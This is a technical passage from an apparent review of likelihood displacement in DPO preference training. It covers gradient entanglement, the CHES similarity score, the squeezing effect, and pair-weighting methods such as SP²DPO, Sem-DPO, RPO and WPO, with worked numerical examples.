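Yuan and colleagues explain the joint fall with a first-order approximation. Let w and l be the gradients of the winning and losing log-probabilities. One step of gradient descent on a single pair moves the model's parameters by

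C · (w − l), with C = η · β · σ(−m)

where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step, so

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · (‖w‖² − ⟨w, l⟩)

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · (⟨w, l⟩ − ‖l‖²)

Here ‖w‖ is the norm (length) of w, and ⟨w, l⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Because ⟨w, l⟩ appears in both lines, each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖w − l‖², which is never negative, so the step never narrows the gap, however each response changes.

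| Inner product ⟨w, l⟩ | Winning response | Losing response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖w‖² and ‖l‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖w‖² but below ‖l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖l‖² but below ‖w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

Suppose w has norm 1, l has norm 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then 1 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The winning log-probability changes by (1 − 1.2)C = −0.2C and the losing one by (1.2 − 2.25)C = −1.05C. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 0.85C. The next table varies the norms and the cosine.

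| ‖w‖ | ‖l‖ | Cosine | Winning response | Losing response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.05 | +0.20 | +0.85 |

If the winning response's gradient has norm 1 and the losing response's has norm 1.5, the winning response becomes less likely once the cosine between the gradients exceeds 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the norms are equal, the winning response becomes more likely and the losing one less likely at any cosine below 1. Displacement therefore requires the losing gradient to be larger as well as similar in direction. Yuan and colleagues found that the losing gradient is often larger.

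Pair weights, target margins and separate βs change only C, so the winning response in the example still falls at any positive weight.

The probability of the losing response can also rise, which matters when the aim is to make a harmful response rarer. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR summaries, the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses both tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama 3 8B, while the gap between them grew in both models.

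### What happens after the first different token

Shared wording makes the two gradients more alike. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ by one token in the middle, using a simplified model that learns the scores of the possible next tokens directly. The tokens before the difference don't change, because their winning and losing gradients cancel. At the difference, the winning token's log-probability rises by 1 − p⁺ + p⁻ in units of C, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the winning and losing tokens. (The published formula swaps the signs of the two probabilities, but the result is positive either way.)

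The shared tokens after the difference lose probability in the winning response, provided the model assigns each of them at least as high a probability after the winning token as after the losing one. Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the winning response and 0.7 in the losing one, and only one other token is possible. The gradient for a token is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so it is three times as large in the losing response. Both gradients point in the same direction, and the update subtracts the larger losing gradient from the smaller winning one. The token's log-probability in the winning response therefore changes by 2 × (0.1² − 0.1 × 0.3) = −0.04.

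If the model gave the two differing tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the gain at that position would be 0.7. Eighteen shared tokens like the one above would outweigh this gain, and the winning response as a whole would become less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the log-probability of the winning response rose. It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two responses' gradients was also higher with the longer ending. For individual tokens, the cosine was negative between "Positive" and "Negative" and close to 1 for some of the identical tokens.

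However, in both of these shared-ending cases, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the winning response to rise, yet it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The formula also describes plain gradient descent on one pair, while practical training averages over many pairs and usually rescales the update for each parameter. The approximation explains how both responses can fall but does not reliably predict whether they will.

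### How "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

Shared wording can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with single-token responses. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and chose a winning and a losing answer. After briefly fine-tuning each model on the winning answers, they trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

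| Model | Winning token | Losing token | Winning token's probability | Gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

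These are the largest falls at any point in training, so the probability may have recovered later. When "Yes" competed with "No", the lost probability went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which did no harm. When the two answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability.

Displacement can occur without limited model capacity, many training examples or initial fine-tuning, which earlier papers had proposed as causes. It occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example, and in models that had not had the initial fine-tuning.

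Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the last step of a language model's calculation. The model summarises the text so far in a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has its own vector W(z), the token unembedding, and its score is the inner product of W(z) with h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Training on a pair with winning token y⁺ and losing token y⁻ moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), which raises the score of every token whose unembedding points that way.

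If the two answers mean nearly the same thing, subtracting their vectors cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may point in a direction unrelated to that shared meaning or even opposite to it. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents negation. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, 1), and one unit of training moves h in that direction.

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
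|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (winning) | (2, 0) | 85% | −2 | −0.3 |
| Never (losing) | (3, −1) | 5% | −4 | −2.3 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 10% | +2 | +3.7 |

"No" gains on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains on both. The log-probability changes here are first-order. Training also updates the unembeddings, which always pushes up the winning token's probability. In this example, that update adds 0.2 · ‖h‖² to the log-probability change for "No", so its probability still falls if ‖h‖² is below 1.5.

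More generally, Razin and colleagues prove that the downward pressure on a single winning token grows with

⟨W(y⁺), W(y⁻)⟩ + Σ π(z) · ⟨W(z), W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)⟩

where the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first term measures how similar the two answers are. The second measures how far the update favours other tokens, and gives most weight to those that are already likely. The proof treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change freely, whereas a real network produces them all with shared parameters. It also covers only the change at a given moment, not the whole course of training.

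### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the winning response, and H⁻ the same sum for the losing response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the responses are more similar in the way that matters for displacement. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, but with hidden embeddings instead of gradients and the sign reversed. If H⁺ and H⁻ had norms of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score would be 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

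The exact theory multiplies the inner product for each pair of token positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in real models and datasets, so CHES sets them all to 1. It also leaves out the effect of the token unembeddings. With these simplifications, computing CHES takes only one pass of the data through the model and no gradients.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback with OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then trained a separate model on each subset and measured how the winning responses' log-probability changed. For every model, the changes followed the order of the scores exactly, with larger falls at higher scores. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the winning responses became more likely.

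They repeated the test with two other similarity measures. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement, and the winning responses gained probability in almost all of those subsets. The results for CHES were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with the IPO loss.

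Length may explain part of this success. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer losing response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer losing response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer winning one. The comparison did not test the difference in length separately, so it is unclear how much CHES adds beyond a simple token count.

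A length-normalised version uses the average embedding of each response instead of the sum:

normalised CHES = ⟨H⁺/|y⁺|, H⁻/|y⁻|⟩ − ‖H⁺/|y⁺|‖²

Razin and colleagues used this version to choose which pairs to remove from a safety dataset.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

That dataset came from an experiment in which displacement defeated the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it was the winner; otherwise, a reward model chose.

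After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, because the training data contained only unsafe prompts and never favoured a non-refusal over a refusal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Like the pair "No" and "Never", these pairs train the model to prefer one refusal to another, which can shift probability to a response that complies. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals also tended to have higher normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each.

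Razin and colleagues trained separate models on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. The reward model's choice of winner does not explain the fall either, because choosing the winner at random in same-type pairs gave similar results. Training on a different set of responses, written by a range of models and labelled by people, caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals.

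These 2024 results come from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters and a dataset with an unusually high share of near-identical pairs. They show that displacement can be severe, but not how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another explanation, based on how softmax redistributes probability. Suppose a model predicts one token from a fixed hidden state h, and only its unembeddings are trained. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a losing token reduces that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. The most likely of those other tokens therefore gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though their scores rise. Ren and Sutherland call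 this the squeezing effect.

The table gives an example with a step size of 1 and ‖h‖ = 1. The last column adds the other half of the DPO update, which raises the winning token.

| Token | Before | After pushing down the losing token only | After the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% | 52% |
| Winning | 20% | 14% | 41% |
| Another token | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Losing | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

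Pushing down the losing token, which had only 1% of the probability, reduced the winning token's probability by almost a third. The effect is weaker if the losing token is initially more likely. If it started at 30% and the other tokens kept their proportions, the same step would reduce the winning token's probability by only about 3% of its value.

This matters because preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, to which the model being trained assigns low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, likewise links squeezing to "easy negatives", which are losing responses whose loss is small but whose gradient is still too large.

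Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback and tracked the winning and losing responses, rephrasings of both and several other kinds of text. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability went, they measured the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position, given the preceding tokens of the winning response. The total for these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

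The result shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. It doesn't show that any particular response became more likely, because the model's top choices can change during training and may not form a sensible text when put together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models repeat phrases after DPO.

They also tested the cause by fine-tuning a model on both the winning and the losing responses before DPO, so that the losing ones were no longer unlikely. During DPO, the other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top choices gained it more slowly. The table gives this model's win rate against one fine-tuned only on winning responses.

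| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse responses slightly hurt the model at first but helped it after DPO, as the squeezing explanation predicts. However, the measured size of the benefit differs between the two judges.

### Can squeezing explain displacement?

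Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it. The losing half of the update raises each token's score by that token's probability, and the winning half lowers it by the same amount. These changes cancel, leaving the winning token's score up by 1 and the losing token's down by 1. The winning token therefore always gains, as in the last column of the example. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a special case with fixed hidden embeddings.

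The objection is correct for single tokens and a fixed h, but it doesn't rule out squeezing in longer responses. The cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text. Once the winning and losing responses differ, their later tokens no longer do, so an upward push in one context need not offset a downward push in the other. Ren and Sutherland's formula for whole responses has separate terms for the two influences, and they acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in that case. They also describe Razin and colleagues' conclusions as well aligned with their own, without addressing the disagreement about the cause.

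The two explanations also differ on which pairs are dangerous. Under the squeezing explanation, they are pairs whose losing response the model gives a low probability, while under the embedding explanation they are pairs whose losing response resembles the winning one. The refusal experiment favours the embedding explanation, because the model had written both responses itself, so neither was likely to have a very low probability. Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuning test favours squeezing, although fine-tuning on the losing responses may have changed the embeddings too. Both mechanisms may operate, in proportions that vary with the data.

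In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon. They prove that pushing down the losing token makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. But their theory keeps the hidden embeddings fixed and analyses the losing half of the update by itself, so the objection still applies. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, an optimiser that counteracts this growth raised the winning responses' probability and stopped the most confident responses from gaining. These results support a role for curvature in real models, beyond the simplified one in the proof.

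*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the squeezing explanation for why both responses become less likely, and uses a model with trainable features to score the influence of individual tokens. The score is meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

### Spillover from other pairs

Updates from other pairs can also lower a winning response's log-probability. To first order, this log-probability changes by the sum of Cⱼ · ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ − lⱼ⟩ over all pairs j in the batch, where wᵢ is its gradient. If the response's own pair contributes +0.2 and each of ten related pairs contributes −0.05, the total change is −0.3.

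Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of reversal in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one training step on a single pair, the winning response became more likely and the losing one less likely. Unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the winning one also became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many of the winning responses became less likely.

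Their theory predicts that a response's probability should rise if the response wins more often in the data than the model's current margins imply. At the start of training, the margins imply a win rate of 50%, so the probability of a response that has won its only comparison should always rise. But the theory includes only the effect of a response's own gradient, and the falls in the larger experiment show that effects between responses can outweigh it.

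Kim and colleagues attribute these effects to similarity in meaning. The single-pair test supports this, but the whole-dataset test does not separate meaning from other things responses share, such as format or common phrases.

Razin and colleagues derive two ways in which training on one pair can make another pair's single-token winning response less likely, provided the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings. The first pair may contradict the second by having the second's winning token as its losing response. Pairs can also interfere when their labels don't conflict. If the first pair involves two other tokens, and the model already assigns its winning token a higher probability than its losing one on the second pair's prompt, then raising that winning token takes probability from the second pair's winning token.

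### When displacement is harmless

The exact probability of a long winning response matters little in itself. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −139 will almost certainly never appear word for word, and the same is true at −150. It matters more whether other good responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the winning one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

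Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because questions often have many acceptable answers and DPO has often improved performance on such tasks. But a mathematical problem has few correct answers, so probability that leaves a correct solution will usually go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues see the lower mathematics and reasoning scores that several groups found after DPO as an instance of catastrophic displacement.

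A high likelihood for the winning response does not reliably indicate that a model produces better outputs. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a third loss, using six settings for each. They used a reward model to compare the outputs on 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher likelihood for the winning responses nor a larger likelihood gap between winning and losing responses consistently improved the outputs. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps often went with worse outputs, especially after 1,000 training steps.

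Output quality had a curved relationship with the likelihood of the winning response. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line, a substantial reduction even though an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat. Models with a higher likelihood were better at recalling facts, while those with a slightly lower likelihood had more varied outputs and did better on new prompts. These are correlations across training runs and checkpoints, so they don't show that lowering the likelihood caused the better results.

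Shi and colleagues identify two signs that the winning response's probability has fallen too far, both based on the model's most likely next tokens (they used the top ten). The first is a fall in the entropy of the distribution over these tokens. Entropy normally rises at first, because the distribution becomes more even as the winning response loses probability. If it then starts to fall, other tokens are taking over from those in the winning response. The second sign is a fall in the top tokens' combined probability, which makes outputs more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer.

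Pushing down losing responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into those that raise the probability of winning responses and those that lower the probability of losing ones. The latter had no clear effect on what the model learned about data like its training set, but they affected its behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, removing the gradient from losing responses could reduce that advantage.

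## Weighting or filtering pairs by similarity

If pairs with similar responses cause displacement, one remedy is to drop them or give them less weight. But papers on DPO use "similarity" to mean four different things: how alike the two responses are, how close the winning response is to its prompt, how closely two prompts are related, or how closely a pair resembles what the current model would write. A pair can be similar in one sense and not in another. For example, two refusals of a dangerous request may be almost identical but have little in common with the request.

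### Dropping pairs with similar responses

Razin and colleagues used the CHES score, which compares the hidden embeddings of the two responses in a pair, to filter the safety dataset that had made models refuse less often. They trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores.

Without normalisation, the filter would partly select pairs by response length. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same unit vector. A winning response of 100 tokens and a losing one of 200 would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. Swapping the lengths would change the score to −20,000, even though the embeddings would still be identical. The normalised score is zero in both cases.

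Training on the filtered pairs prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a supervised loss term that directly raises the probability of the winning response also prevented it, but filtering increased the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. With larger shares, displacement returned and refusal rates fell.

This is the most direct evidence that a similarity filter can counteract harmful displacement. But most pairs in this unusual dataset contained two refusals, and pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest similarity scores. Dropping all such pairs might therefore achieve much of the benefit without any embeddings. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the filter helps in general instruction following.

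### A separate β from a rated gap: SP²DPO

A low CHES score indicates that the model represents two responses differently, but not that the difference matters. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, had other language models judge the difference instead. The raters give each pair a magnitude from 0 to 1 for the gap between the responses, and a confidence from 0 to 1 that the gap is real and justifies the label. The product of the two sets the pair's β:

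βᵢ = 0.03 + 0.27 · magnitude · confidence

Three models rate every pair, each with three differently worded prompts. The default method takes each model's median rating over the prompts, converts it to a β, and averages the β values over the models. The models also classify the gap between the two responses, for example as a matter of safety, factuality or style, but the category does not affect β.

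A serious factual error with a magnitude and confidence of 0.9 gets a β of about 0.25. A doubtful difference in style, with a magnitude of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.5, gets 0.07. The larger β gives a stronger update, as He and colleagues describe it, but only early in training. The table shows how the gradient factor β · σ(−m) changes as the gap between ρ(y⁺) and ρ(y⁻) grows.

| Gap in ρ | Factual error, β = 0.25 | Style difference, β = 0.07 |
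|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

At a gap of 20, the doubtful pair gets an update about eight times as large as the clear pair's. He and colleagues prove that no fixed multiplier on the loss can reproduce the effect of separate βs, but part of the difference is that doubtful pairs can get larger updates than clear ones.

They trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

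| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best of three βs | 7.5% | 41.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Random β for each pair | 6.0% | 39.4% | – | 32.0% |
| SP²DPO, default | 6.8% | 41.0% | – | 34.2% |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.6% | 42.2% | 31.2% | 34.2% |

The default version beat random βs by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings probably carry some useful information, but it did not beat DPO with a tuned β on any of the three models. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of the four, but He and colleagues chose it by its score on the same benchmark, from a larger set of options than the three βs they tried for DPO. The main practical benefit is therefore avoiding a search for β, though the method requires nine ratings per pair.

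SP²DPO does not address displacement, because giving each pair its own β does not change the direction of that pair's update. Two nearly identical refusals would probably get a low β, which would slow their displacement at first but let it continue for longer.

### Closeness to the prompt: Sem-DPO

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, address a different fault. They train a language model to rewrite a user's description of an image so that an image generator produces a more attractive picture. A rewrite can win on attractiveness while changing what the user asked for. Sem-DPO therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

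W = exp(−α · d)

where d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the user's description and the winning rewrite. A frozen encoder computes the distances before training. With α = 8, the setting in the main experiments, a distance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.45 and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.09.

The researchers built the preference data from 50,000 descriptions, using a supervised model to generate candidate rewrites. They turned each rewrite into an image with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used a model of human preferences to choose the winners. They tested the trained models on 200 descriptions from each of three datasets. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the user's description.

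| Source of the prompt | COCO | DiffusionDB | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own description | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.268 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| DPO | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| Sem-DPO | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.273 |

Sem-DPO beat DPO by 2–7% on this score, less than the 8–12% reported in the paper's abstract. A GPT-2 version did gain about 10% on COCO. Sem-DPO also scored 6–10% higher on HPSv2.1, a measure of human preference, so in this task, keeping the user's meaning did not make the images less appealing.

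Mohamed and colleagues attribute the drift in meaning to DPO. But the supervised model drifted further from the user's description than the DPO model did, so much of the drift may have begun before preference training.

A weighting strength (α) of 4 gave the best match to the description, and 8 gave slightly better preference scores. All the scores fell at 10 and above, probably because too few pairs still had much influence.

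Sem-DPO's theoretical guarantees are weaker than the paper suggests. One result bounds the difference between Sem-DPO's loss and the loss after discarding every pair above a distance threshold t. The bound is proportional to 1 − exp(−αt), so it is zero when α = 0. But Sem-DPO is then standard DPO, which discards nothing, so the bound can't be right for small α. A second result correctly shows that an image stays close to the user's description if the rewritten prompt does and the generator follows that prompt, but it doesn't show that training keeps the rewritten prompt close.

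Sem-DPO might make displacement worse. Its weight does not depend on the losing rewrite, and it is highest when the winning rewrite hardly changes the user's description. If the losing rewrite also stays close to the description, the two rewrites resemble each other, and CHES filtering is designed to remove such pairs.

The weight also makes little sense for most tasks other than rewriting. A good rewrite should resemble its prompt, but an answer can be good without resembling the question, and one that merely repeated the question would get the highest weight.

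### Contrasting responses to related prompts

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, also compare the winning response to one prompt with the losing responses to others in the same batch. With M pairs, this gives M² comparisons instead of M. For winning response i and losing response j, the loss is

−log σ(ωᵢⱼ · β · (ρ(yᵢ⁺) − ρ(yⱼ⁻))), with ωᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ)

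Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the two prompts' embeddings, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights for each winning response add up to one. They are inside the sigmoid, so each comparison effectively has its own β.

If τ = 0.5 and there are eight pairs, with each prompt at a distance of 0.8 from the other seven, the comparison within a prompt gets a weight of 0.41 and each of the seven comparisons across prompts gets 0.08. Together, those seven still outweigh the only comparison that a judge made.

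Those comparisons also lack DPO's theoretical justification. The constant Z cancels for two responses to the same prompt, but each prompt has its own Z, so it doesn't generally cancel between prompts. Yin and colleagues argue that related prompts have similar constants and that the weights suppress comparisons between less related ones. However, Bradley–Terry rewards have no common zero across prompts, so preferences within each prompt can't show whether a good answer to one question should get a higher reward than a poor answer to another.

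The paper's explanation of the method is also misleading. Its example uses a poor answer about sunlight and plant growth as a poor answer to a related question about photosynthesis. But the loss scores each response under its own prompt, so it never directly lowers the probability of the sunlight answer as a reply to the photosynthesis question.

Here, how strongly the update pushes each response also depends on the rest of the batch. The coefficients on a pair's winning and losing responses can differ, whereas in DPO they are equal.

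This could counteract displacement, though only slightly because the weights are so small. Suppose one pair's responses have fallen to ρ = −20 and −30, while the other pairs are at 0 and −10. Every pair has a gap of 10, so DPO gives them all equal weight. The comparisons across prompts push the fallen winning response up more strongly, because it scores below the other losing responses, and push its losing partner down less strongly. They would not correct a fall that all the pairs share.

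Yin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the HH dialogues and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the winning responses in the test data.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| Equal weights for all comparisons | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on the same prompt, the rest shared equally | 69.9% |
| Weights from prompt similarity | 78.5% |

Comparing unrelated prompts therefore hurt performance, and favouring related ones improved it. The gain was 5.1 points with Llama 2 7B and 9.4 with the 13B model, but only 1.2 points when Mistral summarised forum posts. All the methods used β = 0.1, but the weights make the effective β smaller, which may explain some of the difference from DPO.

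The method also depends on batch size. Small batches of varied prompts rarely contain two related ones, and with only two pairs per GPU, the method's win rate was 71.5%, slightly below DPO's. The method can use winning and losing responses that do not share a prompt, and it still reached a 75.0% win rate in that setting.

### Closeness to the model's own output: WPO

Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, which the model in training might never produce. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give less weight to pairs containing such responses. They imagine sampling two responses from the current model and keeping them only if the dataset contains a label for that pair. A pair would then appear in proportion to π(y⁺) · π(y⁻), so weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a version of that product.

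The raw product would be far too small and variable, so WPO uses the average log-probability per token. It also corrects for how predictable the text is, since even the model's own output gets a low probability where many continuations are reasonable. The weight for one response is

w(y) = exp((1/|y|) · Σₜ log[π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)²])

where v runs over every possible token at position t. The sum Σᵥ π(v)² is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point. The pair's weight is w(y⁺) · w(y⁻). If the model considers two tokens equally likely, with probability 0.5 each, the sum is 0.5 and choosing either contributes a factor of 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 at the same kind of position would contribute about 0.02 before averaging.

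The method computes these weights from the current model but blocks gradients through them. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, which would shrink the weight instead of improving the preference. For the version without the correction for predictability, the gradient would be

w(y⁺) · w(y⁻) · [∇L + L · (g⁺/|y⁺| + g⁻/|y⁻|)]

where L is the DPO loss, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The second term pushes both responses down. With β = 0.01, as in the experiments, and responses of 200 tokens, it would cut the initial upward push on the winning response from 0.005 to about 0.0015, and raise the downward push on the losing one from 0.005 to about 0.0085 (before multiplying by the pair weight). Blocking the gradient therefore removes an extra source of displacement.

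Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on pairs written entirely by other models and on mixed data, which combined the starting model's responses with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs.

| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, other models' responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
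| Mistral 7B, mixed | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 44.2% | 45.8% |

On Mistral with other models' responses, the weights without the correction for predictability raised the score only to 22.0%. The full weights also improved IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%, but SimPO only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

In WPO, weighting pairs by the losing response alone worked about as well as using both responses, while using only the winning response did worse than standard DPO in most settings. This fits Ren and Sutherland's squeezing explanation, in which pushing down already unlikely responses concentrates probability on the model's top choices. WPO gives less weight to pairs whose losing response is already unlikely.

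If similar embeddings cause the displacement, though, WPO does little to prevent it. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the model had written both responses itself, so WPO would give most of those harmful pairs a high weight. WPO also doesn't change the direction of any pair's update.

Displacement persisted in a test on speech generation. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. With β = 0.1, DPO lowered the log-probability of the recordings by 0.348 per token and WPO by 0.295, which made the average token probability about 29% and 26% lower. No tracked recording became more likely under either method. The share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 3.9% to 4.6% with DPO and to 4.8% with WPO.

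### Is WPO's weight the right one?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO uses the wrong weight for its stated purpose. To make data from one model represent another, the standard correction divides the new model's probability by the old one's:

[π(y⁺) · π(y⁻)] / [π_source(y⁺) · π_source(y⁻)]

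Responses that the source model generates often are already more likely to appear in the dataset. WPO weights responses by their probability under the current model but doesn't divide by their probability under the source model, so these responses keep their extra influence on training. The weight would be correct only if the source model generated every response with equal probability.

The objection is sound, but the ratio is hard to use. It requires the source model's probabilities, which developers often lack for datasets written by many models, and it varies enormously between pairs. Ackermann and colleagues, whose own method applies the ratio to a reward model, raise it to the power of 0.001. This turns even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1, so the weights are nearly uniform in practice.

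They also compared WPO with DPO, using a separate reward model as the judge. On summarisation, WPO was 3.3 points ahead with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, about one point ahead with two other models and 0.3 points behind with a fourth. On short chatbot answers, it was 1.5 and 3.1 points behind. The summarisation pairs came from each model's own starting version, so WPO had less mismatch to correct than in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Most of these results come from a single run.

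### Near-duplicate filters in current practice

Some developers filter pairs with much simpler rules. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite discouraging explanations of events, such as blaming a missed pay rise on a lack of talent. They sampled several rewrites of each explanation, had a language model score them from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and paired the best with the worst. They dropped pairs whose average scores differed by less than 0.5, removed near-duplicates with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, and then trained with standard DPO.

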